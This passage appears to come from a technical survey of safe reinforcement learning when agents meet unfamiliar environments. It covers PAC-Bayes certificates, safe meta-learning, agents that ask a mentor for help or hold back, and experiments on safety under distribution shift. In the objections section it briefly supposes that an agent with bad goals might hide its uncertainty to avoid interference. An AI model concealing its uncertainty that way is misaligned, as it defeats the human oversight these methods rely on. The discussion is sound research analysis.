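The method also worked with a neural network that chose how a robot arm should grasp objects. After training on 2,000 objects, the network had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%, and it lifted 82% of 1,000 new ones. The same network trained without the divergence penalty lifted about 78%.

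For a small drone, tests on 1,000 simulated obstacle courses gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone completed 18 of 20 flights. Twenty flights are too few to confirm the figure, since 18 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The guarantee applies to real courses only if the simulator reproduces how the drone flies and the kinds of course it will meet.

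### Correlated steps in one environment

Because Majumdar and colleagues count each run as one example, it does not matter to them that every moment in a run depends on the one before. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, analyse runs step by step and have to allow for this dependence. They use the mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps after which the agent's starting state no longer affects where it is likely to be. For T runs of H steps, with rewards between 0 and R and a discount factor γ, the expected return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the measured return minus

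√( R² (1 − γ²ᴴ) / (T (1 − γ²)) × τ × [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2 / δ)] )

For 1,000 long runs with R = 1, γ = 0.99, a divergence of 5, δ = 0.05 and a mixing time of ten steps, the deduction is about 2, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. It rises to about 6.5 if the mixing time is 100 steps. The data needed for the new bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example, whereas earlier bounds of this kind needed data that grew with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 million.

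The bound certifies return only in new runs of the environment that supplied the data, not in a second building. Zitouni and colleagues distinguish it from safety in the sense of avoiding obstacles. It would not rule out harm even if a designer gave a reward of 1 for each harmless step and 0 for each harmful one. After a thousand harmless runs, it would certify a return of about 98 out of 100, which still allows about two harmful steps per run, and so a fall on every run.

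The agent also has to estimate the mixing time, and an estimate that is too low makes the certificate stronger than the data justify. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how long rewards stay correlated. They sensibly keep the highest estimate so far, but a week of data can still miss the effect of a fire door that closes once a month. In four simulated walking and running tasks, the certified return rose as the policy improved, and the agent performed about as well as a standard algorithm without a certificate.

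### Generating risky states

A random sample contains few examples of the situations where a policy is most likely to fail. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* presents a way to produce more of them. After a first round of training, the method records 1,000 runs and labels each safe or unsafe. A variational autoencoder gives every state a position in a latent space. This is a neural network that converts images into latent states, like those in the Skittles experiment, and back again.

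The method then draws two boundaries in that space, each a linear barrier function. It grows a strict safe region outwards from the starting states, which it assumes are safe, and shrinks a looser region inwards from almost the whole space. States inside the loose region but outside the strict one count as "tentatively unsafe". The method picks points there, shifts them slightly and decodes them into new states. If the simulator allows it, the agent practises from these states directly. Otherwise it practises from starting states that earlier led to similar ones.

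The paper gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking the safety constraints, with 99.9% confidence. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the bounds were 11% and 41% before the extra practice and 9% and 18% after it. For a cart balancing a pole, they were 21% and 48% before and 10% and 15% after. With the same amount of ordinary training instead, the upper bounds were 45% for Ant and 43% for the cart. With the best competing method, they were 24% and 19%.

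Targeted practice therefore seems to help, but the figures are less reliable as measures of risk. With no violations in 1,000 runs and one adjustable parameter, the paper's simplified formula gives a limit of zero, whereas the theorem behind it gives about 0.7%. The autoencoder also learns from states the agent has visited, so it is more likely to produce variations on familiar dangers than new kinds of danger.

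### Safety while adapting

The robot may also need to learn after it arrives in a new building. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new task with little experience. Adapting can be dangerous because the agent tries out policies in a real environment it does not yet know.

*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves what it describes as the first guarantees for this problem. They bound the average violation across tasks, which can be low even when the violations on one task are severe. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) instead keeps the policy within its cost limits at every stage of adaptation. The agent starts from a policy that is safe on every task in the distribution, and no update lowers its reward. However, *Constrained Meta Reinforcement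 Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) points out that this guarantee assumes the agent knows the new task.

Ni and Kamgarpour remove that assumption.

1. In simulation, where violations do no harm, the agent samples tasks until a small set of representatives lies close to almost all of them.
2. It learns a nearly optimal policy for each representative and one cautious policy that is safe on all of them with some margin.
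3. In the real task, it starts with the cautious policy, then uses the most promising of the others in a small share of runs.
4. If the rewards and costs differ from what training predicted, it discards that policy and tries the next one. If they match, it raises the share.

With high probability, every mixture the agent uses provably satisfies the safety constraint, but that constraint applies to an expected total. Suppose safety scores run from −10 to 10, a policy needs at least 0, and the cautious policy scores 5 after an allowance for error. With a discount factor of 0.9, the method's formula sets the new policy's first share of the mixture at 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. Even if the new policy scores −10, the mixture scores 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is acceptable. The agent chooses between the two policies once, at the start of each run, so in one run out of five it follows an untested policy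 throughout. All of those runs could end in harm without violating the guarantee.

The number of real runs grows with the number of representatives, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The number of representatives can grow exponentially with the number of properties in which tasks differ. The simulation also needs many samples. With δ = 0.001, the algorithm starts by drawing about 48 million tasks, and with 100 representatives the theorem then holds with about 93% confidence. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a much smaller problem, a 7 × 7 grid in which tasks differed only in how often a move went astray. All the policies stayed within the limit on ten new tasks, and the agent lost about half as much reward while learning as the best competing method.

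Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, drop the average and ask for the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state. They calculate it from the physical state x together with the agent's belief b about which task it faces:

V(x, b) = max over a of E[ V(x′, b′) ], with V = 0 in every unsafe state

Suppose the robot assigns a 90% probability to the floor being dry and 10% to it being wet, and its present speed is safe only on a dry floor. Driving on at that speed then has a value of 0.9. Testing the brakes early has a value of 1, because it does no harm on either floor and leaves time to choose the right speed. The same position and speed can be safe or unsafe depending on what the robot has learned.

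The theory assumes that beliefs are updated exactly and that the list of possibilities includes the true one. Li and colleagues use neural networks to approximate the beliefs and values, without a guarantee. They trained a simulated running robot on 100 target speeds and tested it on 30 others, some above a safety limit. The robot almost never broke the limit, while a method that constrained only the average cost kept breaking it.

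### What broad sampling can offer

Sampling can handle the open shaft that violated the smoothness assumption. If one building in a hundred has a shaft, a random sample of 1,000 floors will include about ten with shafts, and a policy that cannot cope with them will fail there. Nobody has to anticipate shafts or find a Lipschitz constant for their edges. The bound for a finished policy depends on the number of floors sampled, not the number of state variables, so it applies equally to a robot that steers by camera. Sampling can also test a robot together with its safety filter, including any mistakes in the filter's model.

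The premise is also unusually easy to satisfy. An engineer can make it true by choosing test floors at random from the list of buildings where the robot will work, whereas assuming that a floor is smooth does not make it smooth. Broad training also helps by giving the policy practice on many kinds of floor before the test.

Simulation makes very large samples practical. Majumdar and colleagues needed about 0.01 seconds per simulated run, so a million runs would take less than three hours on one processor. Observing no failures in a million fresh environments would limit the failure rate to three in a million. But the bound applies only to buildings like those in the simulator, which have open shafts only if someone has added them. Testing in real buildings includes the shafts that are already there, but the robot falls into them during the test.

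### Rare harm and a changed source

A 1% limit is far too weak for many uses. If customers have 50,000 floors, it allows the robot to fall on 500 of them. Lowering the limit to one floor in 100,000 takes 300,000 fresh floors without a fall. The PAC-Bayes bound, which uses the training floors, requires about 1.8 million for the same limit if the divergence is still 6.9. A single fall in the sample raises the limit, so the robot has to be extremely safe to pass the test.

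The guarantee also stops holding when the source of environments changes, for example because the manufacturer starts selling to hospitals. Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to this case by assuming that the divergence between the new distribution and the old one is at most a known B. They tested the extended bound by making the cylinders larger on average than in training, with B = 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the true rate was about 92%.

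Even a small change weakens the guarantee considerably. If the failure rate is 1% under the old distribution, the same value of B allows a rate of about 7% under the new one. The engineer must also know B before the robot has data from the new source. No value of B is large enough to cover a new kind of environment. If one hospital floor in a thousand has an escalator and the office floors had none, the divergence is infinite, no matter how many offices the robot has crossed without falling.

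## Asking for help or holding back in unfamiliar states

A delivery robot trained only in offices has no safety certificate that covers its first hospital escalator. It could stop in front of the escalator and ask staff what to do. Some researchers want robots to do this in every unfamiliar situation, because in some such situations no method could work out the right action from the robot's data.

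Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that has learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients. One day there is also a vase on the worktop. The robot's training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

A safety filter needs a list of harmful outcomes as well as accurate physics. If broken vases are not on the list, the filter will not stop a robot's arm from knocking over a vase, even if it predicts the fall exactly. Designers could add vases to the training, but Plaut argues that they cannot add everything a robot might ever meet, partly because the world keeps changing after training ends. Constant supervision would take too many people. He therefore proposes that the agent recognise when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and then either ask for help or do something it knows to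 be safe.

An agent that asks for help or holds back in unfamiliar states does not have to generalise correctly to every unseen state, but it still has to recognise which states are too unlike the ones it knows.

### When old advice is good enough

An agent that asked its mentor at every step would be safe but useless, so it has to reuse old answers. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues limit the risk of doing so by assuming local generalisation:

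| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The first term on the left is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the present state x if the robot takes the action the mentor would choose there. The second is the chance if it takes the action the mentor chose in another state x′. The difference is the extra risk of copying old advice instead of asking again. Suppose L is 0.01 per metre and, when the robot was six metres from the stairs, the mentor told it to hold its speed. At 5.5 metres, holding speed is at most half a percentage point riskier than what the mentor would do there.

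The assumption follows from ordinary smoothness if the mentor always chooses the safest action. Suppose the safety of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The mentor's action in the old state was at least as safe as any other action there. If the present state is a distance d away, that action's safety has fallen by at most Ld and any other action's has risen by at most Ld, so the mentor's old action is at most 2Ld less safe than the best one.

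Whether local generalisation holds depends on how the designer describes the states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a description based on size alone would violate the assumption, but a description that placed the spots far apart could satisfy it. The agent must be able to measure how far the current state is from certain earlier ones, but it does not need to know L or the full description.

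### A default learner with a familiarity check

The algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe* adds a check for unfamiliar states to a standard learning method called Hedge. Hedge keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following and gives each one a weight.

1. The agent picks a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights, and works out which action that policy would take now.
2. It looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has asked for help, keeps those where the mentor took that same action, and finds the nearest.
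3. If even the nearest is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the action that its chosen policy proposed.
5. On a small random share of steps it asks whether or not the state is familiar, and lowers the weight of each policy that disagrees with the mentor.

The restriction to the same action matters near the stairs. Suppose the chosen policy would have the robot hold its speed two metres from the top stair. The mentor once braked ten centimetres from that spot, but the nearest place where the mentor held speed is four metres further back. With a threshold of one metre, the robot asks the mentor before holding its speed. If any nearby action by the mentor made the spot familiar, the robot would hold its speed without asking.

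Hedge limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the threshold limits the extra risk each time it does. For longer runs the agent uses a smaller threshold. It takes more wrong actions in total, but the risk of each one falls faster than their number grows. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and the agent's regret both tend to zero. Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's.

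This doesn't contradict their Theorem 4.1, under which an agent that rarely asks for help is almost certain to fail in the worst case. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. They offer two versions of this assumption.

One version requires the policy class to have a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of states to which the policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "brake within c metres of the stairs" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single state, some of these rules brake and others don't, but no rule brakes at one distance, such as five metres, and holds speed at a shorter one, such as three. This version also requires that no set of states be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. With a uniform distribution and σ = 0.1,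 a stretch that makes up 1% of the corridor can come up with a probability of at most 10%.

The other version lets an adversary choose every state after watching the agent, but it requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes such an adversary can force. The braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep placing the robot halfway between the closest point where holding speed is known to be correct and the furthest point where braking is known to be correct, and declare the robot's choice wrong each time.

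Plaut and colleagues show that a different algorithm can learn the braking rules even against this adversary. It divides the line of possible distances into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each and reuses the answer there. If the robot keeps returning to an interval, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again where needed. A reused answer can be wrong only in an interval that contains the point where the mentor starts to brake. For a million steps on a line of length 1, with L = 1 and intervals 1/31,623 long, the robot asks at most about 158,000 questions and its regret is at most 0.4%.

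### Environments with no way back

These results compare the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of states, and an agent in Hell looks perfect under that kind of scoring. They also cover only survival, so delivering parcels does not count.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The agent and the mentor now start from the same state but follow their own paths and collect their own rewards, so an agent in Hell misses almost all the reward that a mentor in Heaven collects. The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

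1. Start with a learner that works if it finds out the mentor's action at every step. Let it ask on about k of the T steps, chosen at random, and learn only from those. Each mistake on a step where it asks then represents about T/k mistakes over the whole run.
2. Add the familiarity check with a threshold of ε. Each mistake now increases the risk by at most Lε.
3. Show that low risk implies high reward. The agent never observes rewards or probabilities, so the limit on its total risk holds for every function μ that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues choose functions that measure the chance of moving into particular states. The agent must then be almost as likely as the mentor to reach any given set of good states. With at most one unit of reward per step, its total loss is at most T + 1 times the limit on risk.

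For states described by n numbers, they set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Suppose T is a million and n is 1, so ε is 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 32,000 questions and makes about 32 mistakes, which add a total risk of about 0.032. Multiplying that risk by the million steps gives a loss of about 32,000 units of reward, or 3% of the maximum.

With n = 10, the exponent is 21/22, and both the number of questions and the lost reward rise to about 530,000, so the agent asks for help on more than half of its steps. Reducing that share to 10% takes about 10,000 steps in one dimension and 10²² in ten. The omitted factors raise these figures further. One term in the limit on questions includes the greatest distance between visited states, raised to the power n, so a distance of 2 multiplies that term by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

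Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than linear when n is large, but note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which every error is recoverable. The bounds are therefore high because there are many dimensions to cover, not because some actions are irreversible. Starting with recorded data might lower them, since the agent would not have to learn everything by asking questions.

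### Agents that plan with uncertain models

These agents try to match the mentor and need no model of the environment. Other researchers let the agent plan with its own models and turn to the mentor when those models leave it too uncertain. Their agents are Bayesian, so they start with a probability for each model and update it as data arrive. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies a small, finite version of the problem. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) allow almost any environment.

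| Work | Prior knowledge | Mentor | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A known class of mentor policies, but no prior over environments | Any policy in the class that satisfies local generalisation | Infinitely many, with a measure of distance |
| Kosoy | A finite list of environments and mentors, all equally likely at first, that includes the true ones | Never enters a trap and has some chance of taking the best action | A finite number |
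| Cohen and Hutter | A list of environments, possibly infinite, that includes the true one | A policy from a second such list | No limit, and the future can depend on the whole past |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | A list of environments, possibly infinite, that includes the true one | One or more trusted policies | No limit, and the future can depend on the whole past |

Kosoy's agent regularly draws one hypothesis about the environment from its list, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent lets the mentor act. The agent also deletes hypotheses that have become too improbable.

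Suppose the discount factor is 0.999999, so rewards matter over roughly a million steps. Ignoring constants, the agent loses about 32,000 units of reward, as in the one-dimensional example, but asks the mentor for help only about 32 times. It can also do much better than the mentor, because it approaches the best possible policy even if the mentor seldom takes the best action. But the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses they multiply the loss by at least 1,000, so the bound on the loss is larger than all the reward available.

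Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent shortlists environments in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across the shortlist. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, it samples an environment and a mentor policy from its beliefs. The more the mentor's expected reward exceeds the agent's worst-case reward, the more likely the agent is to ask. It always asks if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

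Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, such as the robot entering an unexplored part of the corridor.

1. Take the true environment and imagine a twin that behaves identically until E happens, after which all rewards are zero for ever.
2. Until E happens, the two environments predict exactly the same data. No amount of experience changes the ratio of their probabilities, which is called c here.
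3. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays on the shortlist, so any action that causes E has a worst case of zero.
4. The agent therefore chooses another action or, if every plan has a worst case of zero, defers to the mentor.

The earlier problem of the two buildings is useful here, because the robot stays out of the unexplored part until the mentor goes in. For the same reason, it also avoids unfamiliar states that are harmless.

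The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial probability of the true environment. With w = 0.2, c = 0.01 and β = 0.9999, this is 5%. For a realistic environment w would be far smaller, although a long initial period under the mentor's control can raise it. The theorem applies only to events that a computer can recognise within set limits on time and memory, but nobody has to list those events in advance. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the chance that it asks for help tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of environments.

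Ebtekar and Cohen get similar caution from a simpler method. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a very large loss as possible. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and the agent assigns it a 1% probability under an untried plan that otherwise yields a reward of 1. The plan's expected value is about −9, so the agent prefers a familiar plan that yields 0.8. If its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor.

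The agent also follows a mentor for random periods to learn. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also prove a safety bound that, unlike Cohen and Hutter's, does not weaken as the environment becomes more complex. But the agent takes a long time to become independent. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formulas imply that a mentor is still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% of the time after a trillion.

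### Holding back when nobody can answer

A robot may have no mentor available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that already has a policy for its task and only decides whether to use it. If the agent holds back, it gets zero reward and learns nothing. If it goes ahead, its reward is at most 1, but it may suffer an arbitrarily large loss.

Each state is described by its distance from the training conditions. At distance zero, going ahead is better than holding back. The reward for going ahead can fall by at most L per unit of distance. In a run of T steps, the agent always holds back beyond a distance of ln T, which is 13.8 for a million steps. With L = 1, one wrong decision within that distance loses less than about 15 units of reward, depending on how finely the agent divides the region, which is a small loss over a million steps. The region can be larger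 in longer runs because the agent has more time to make up for a loss.

The agent divides the region into small bins and averages the rewards it receives in each. It stops going ahead in a bin once even an optimistic estimate of the reward there falls below zero. If the states are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per step, measured against an agent that always makes the right choice, tends to zero.

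Two negative results show why the region must be limited but still contain some of the states. An agent that always goes ahead on its first step, whatever the state, can have an infinite expected loss. If every state is very far from the training conditions, no agent can safely find out whether going ahead would be beneficial.

The positive theorem is weak for short runs. With n = 1 and a million steps, the main term in the bound, T^(2/3) (ln T)², is about 1.9 million, while an agent that always held back would lose at most one million. The method also has to suffer losses in a bin to learn that the bin is harmful. This may be acceptable if the robot spills coffee, but not if it falls on someone. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no single error in their setting is irreparable for every length of run.

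Some experimental evidence suggests that holding back is useful. Plaut and his colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving software tools. Telling the models when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The researchers had not yet tried a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

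### Objections

Plaut answers the objection that human supervision doesn't scale by arguing that one person can supervise many agents if they ask for help only when they need it. How many depends on how often they ask. A thousand robots that each ask on 3% of their steps produce 30 questions per step, and at the 53% rate for ten dimensions they produce 530. Plaut accepts that supervision becomes unworkable at some point. He argues that nobody should deploy agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do so anyway. This is one reason he also studies agents that hold back without help.

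The theorems also assume that the mentor replies before the agent acts, but a person may need several seconds, which can be too late. Plaut proposes that the agent do nothing, or follow a safe fallback policy, until help arrives. That works in front of an escalator but not for the car in the fast lane.

The mentor may also be wrong. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may too. They reply that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Cohen and Hutter require less of the mentor in one respect, since their mentor has to avoid carrying out dangerous plans but does not have to recognise them. However, a mentor who, like the agent, has never seen an escalator must also generalise, and none of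 these theorems gives a reason to expect the mentor's judgement to be right.

An agent with bad goals might hide its uncertainty so that nobody interferes. Plaut agrees that this is likely, and says he intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent later. An agent that is unsure of its objective has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it achieve that objective.

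### What a model can add

A model-based robot could use its predictions to ask for help earlier. If it travels at 2 m/s and an answer takes ten seconds, it must ask at least 20 metres before it reaches the unfamiliar floor, or stop and wait. A safety filter can make waiting possible by rejecting any action after which the robot could no longer stop on familiar floor.

Asking for help would also reduce the largest term in the earlier bound on harm. In that example the bound was 21%, made up of 1% for model error and 20% for the chance of leaving the covered states. If a mentor takes over as soon as the robot leaves those states, and then has at most a 1% chance of causing harm, the bound falls to 1% + 20% × 1%, or 1.2%.

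The robot has no more data than before, and its model is no more accurate. But it must notice every time it leaves the covered states. If it notices only half the time, the bound goes back up to about 11%.

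## Whether safety learned in training survives in new environments

An agent may still act safely where it has no guarantee. A robot certified only for offices may cross a hospital floor safely, because much of what it has learned about stairs and brakes applies there too. Approaches to unseen states differ on how far to rely on this. Broad sampling depends on what an agent learns in many environments carrying over to similar ones, while Plaut wants an agent to ask for help or hold back whenever a situation is unfamiliar. Experiments can measure how much safety carries over when no further assumptions are made.

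### Treating patients the agent has not met

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports such an experiment on simulated diabetes patients. Every five minutes the agent can recommend insulin or a meal, and it tries to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Low glucose is the more urgent danger, and too much insulin can cause it.

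The right dose depends on the patient. Suppose two units of insulin lower one patient's glucose from 180 to 100. In a patient who is 1.5 times as sensitive to insulin, the same dose lowers it to 60, which is dangerous. The agent cannot observe this sensitivity and has only indirect evidence of it, such as glucose readings, recent meals and the amount of insulin still active.

Kwon and colleagues compared eight algorithms that try to keep the expected total safety cost within a limit during training. None of the algorithms plans with a learned model or has a proof of safety for new patients. The simulator modelled ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, and covered type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one.

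Each algorithm trained a policy for each age group and treatment, using one-day episodes with a single patient. Training lasted five million steps, or nearly 48 years of simulated time. The policy then treated the other nine patients in the group for seven days, with no further learning. The table gives the share of time glucose was in the safe range and a risk index, which rises when glucose is dangerously high or low.

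| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
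| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

For seven of the algorithms, time in range was about 8 to 13 percentage points lower on unseen patients than on training patients, a loss of two to three hours a day. Kwon and colleagues set targets of more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. All seven met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the unseen ones. PCPO already did so badly on its training patients that its safety could not fall much further.

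This is a hard test, because an agent that has treated only one patient has no data on how patients differ. Training on several patients might well have narrowed the gap. Some of the unseen patients may also be harder to treat than the first in their group. The longer test does not explain the drop, since the scores for the training patients also come from seven-day runs.

The patients were simulated with systems of equations, so the percentages may not hold in a clinic. The simulated patients also followed every recommendation that passed some basic safety rules, which real patients may not do.

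### A shield that predicts blood glucose

Kwon and colleagues then gave each policy a safety filter, which they call a predictive shield.

1. The shield takes the insulin doses that the policy favours most and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. For each pair, a learned model predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours.
3. If the lowest predicted value is below 80 mg/dL, or the highest is above an upper threshold, the shield makes the policy less likely to choose that pair.
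4. The agent acts on the adjusted probabilities.

The shield discourages risky actions without forbidding them. Its mildest penalty divides an action's odds by about 148, so an action that the policy would have chosen 90% of the time still has a 6% chance if the alternatives carry no penalty. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule calls for food and penalises all insulin. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield pauses its predictions and the policy largely determines the action, because small prediction errors in this range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

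The model combines several neural networks, each predicting a different pattern of glucose changes. Fitting the model to a new patient's recordings sets the weight of each network. The shield therefore has information about the new patient that the policy did not get from training. The model's two-hour predictions were wrong by 2.8 mg/dL on average.

The shield helped most with type 2 patients who had a pump, raising time in range by 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO. With type 1 patients the same two algorithms gained 8.1 and 4.7 points, and with type 2 patients without a pump they gained 4.5 and 5.2. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points for type 1, but the eight gains they list average 4.5, or about 6.1 without CUP and PCPO.

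On average across the three treatments, four of the shielded algorithms recovered to roughly the scores they had on the training patients without a shield. CUP, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lag remained about four to ten points below theirs.

The shield made almost no difference to time in range for CUP and PCPO with type 1 patients. It adjusts the policy's own probabilities, so it helps little when the policy rarely favours a good action. With type 2 patients who had no pump, the shield made glucose more variable for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, although time in range rose slightly. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield, because it kept alternating between a large dose of insulin when glucose was high and food when the dose pushed glucose too low.

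Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the predictive shield. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If the shield permits an action only when the lowest predicted value is at least 70 + ε, then true glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The proof only requires subtracting the largest assumed overestimate, ε, from the lowest permitted prediction, 70 + ε.

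The difficulty with new patients is now whether the assumption about ε and α holds for them. The threshold of 80 corresponds to an ε of 10, but a low average error does not show how often the model overestimates by more than that, which is α. If a model overestimated by 20 mg/dL in one prediction out of fifty, those errors would add only 0.4 mg/dL to its average error, but α would be 2%. The agent also makes 288 decisions a day, and α applies to each one separately. The theorem does not cover penalised actions that the agent takes anyway, or the range in which the shield pauses.

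### Few training environments

Safety can also fail to carry over when the new environments come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is the situation PAC-Bayes bounds address. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained agents on small grids, each with one goal square and one lava square. After training on 1,000 grids, a standard agent still walked into the lava on some new ones.

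Two simple changes reduced these catastrophes. One was to average the action values of nine separately trained networks, so that a single network's mistake mattered less. The other was to add a blocker, a network trained on recorded moves, which stopped any move it predicted would lead straight into lava. With more than 100 training grids, agents with the blocker reached the goal less often than those without it, perhaps because it stopped too many harmless moves.

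Averaging hardly helped in a harder test, a simplified version of CoinRun (the game from the coin experiment) with lava as the only hazard. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each set of 10 to 200 levels. A jump takes about five steps to land, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air, so it makes a fatal mistake well before it falls. The researchers suspect that averaging can also mix incompatible plans. For example, if one agent would take a long run-up and another would stop at the edge, a mixture of their actions might be a short jump into the lava.

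After training on 10 levels, disagreement among the networks helped to predict whether the agent would fall on the next step, but it was less useful for predicting a fall within ten steps. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such warnings to call a person, but unless that person can catch the agent in mid-air, the warning has to come before the jump.

An agent can use a learned model to look further ahead. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) trained a model on varied simulated environments where failures did no harm. In a new environment with unknown dynamics, the agent planned with this model and avoided actions that might lead to a catastrophe. It had fewer failures and higher rewards than other adaptive methods on driving, balancing, running and object-handling tasks. These results support using a model that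 represents its own uncertainty, but they don't guarantee safety in the new environment.

### Obstacles in new places

In-context reinforcement learning lets an agent keep learning in a new environment without changing its network's weights. The network receives a record of the agent's earlier attempts as part of its input, and training teaches it to use that record. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCARED, an agent that is also given a safety budget, which limits how much cost (a measure of unsafe behaviour) it may incur in each episode.

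In one experiment, the agent started at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles. It could observe only its own position, so it found an obstacle by stepping on it, which incurred a cost of one. In training, most obstacles and goals were near the centre, but in testing most were near the edge. The chance of an obstacle at distance d from the centre was proportional to e^(−kd) in training and e^(kd) in testing. With k = 1, a corner square was about 286 times less likely than the central square to hold an obstacle in training, and 286 times more likely in testing.

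After this change, SCARED's rewards rose and its costs fell over repeated attempts, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. The same happened with simulated robots and with target speeds it had not been trained on. A network trained to imitate the learning history of a safe algorithm did reasonably well on the grid, but its costs did not fall in the harder robot tasks. Xu and Zhu's safe meta-learning method earned more reward on the speed tasks but did not reduce violations, even though it could update its weights.

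"Safe" here means within budget. The grid tests used budgets of 1 to 10, and an agent with a budget of 5 could step on five obstacles in an episode and still count as safe. That may be acceptable for light bumps but not for falls down stairs. The agent also received a cost signal in the new environment whenever it hit something. If each collision had given no signal or destroyed the agent, it could not have learned from its own record where the obstacles were.

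Moeini and colleagues prove that if their training procedure converges, the resulting policy meets the cost budget and earns as much reward as the budget allows. The procedure can only measure costs on training tasks, so the theorem does not show that the policy will stay within budget when the obstacles move to the edge. As k grows, the training and test distributions eventually stop overlapping.

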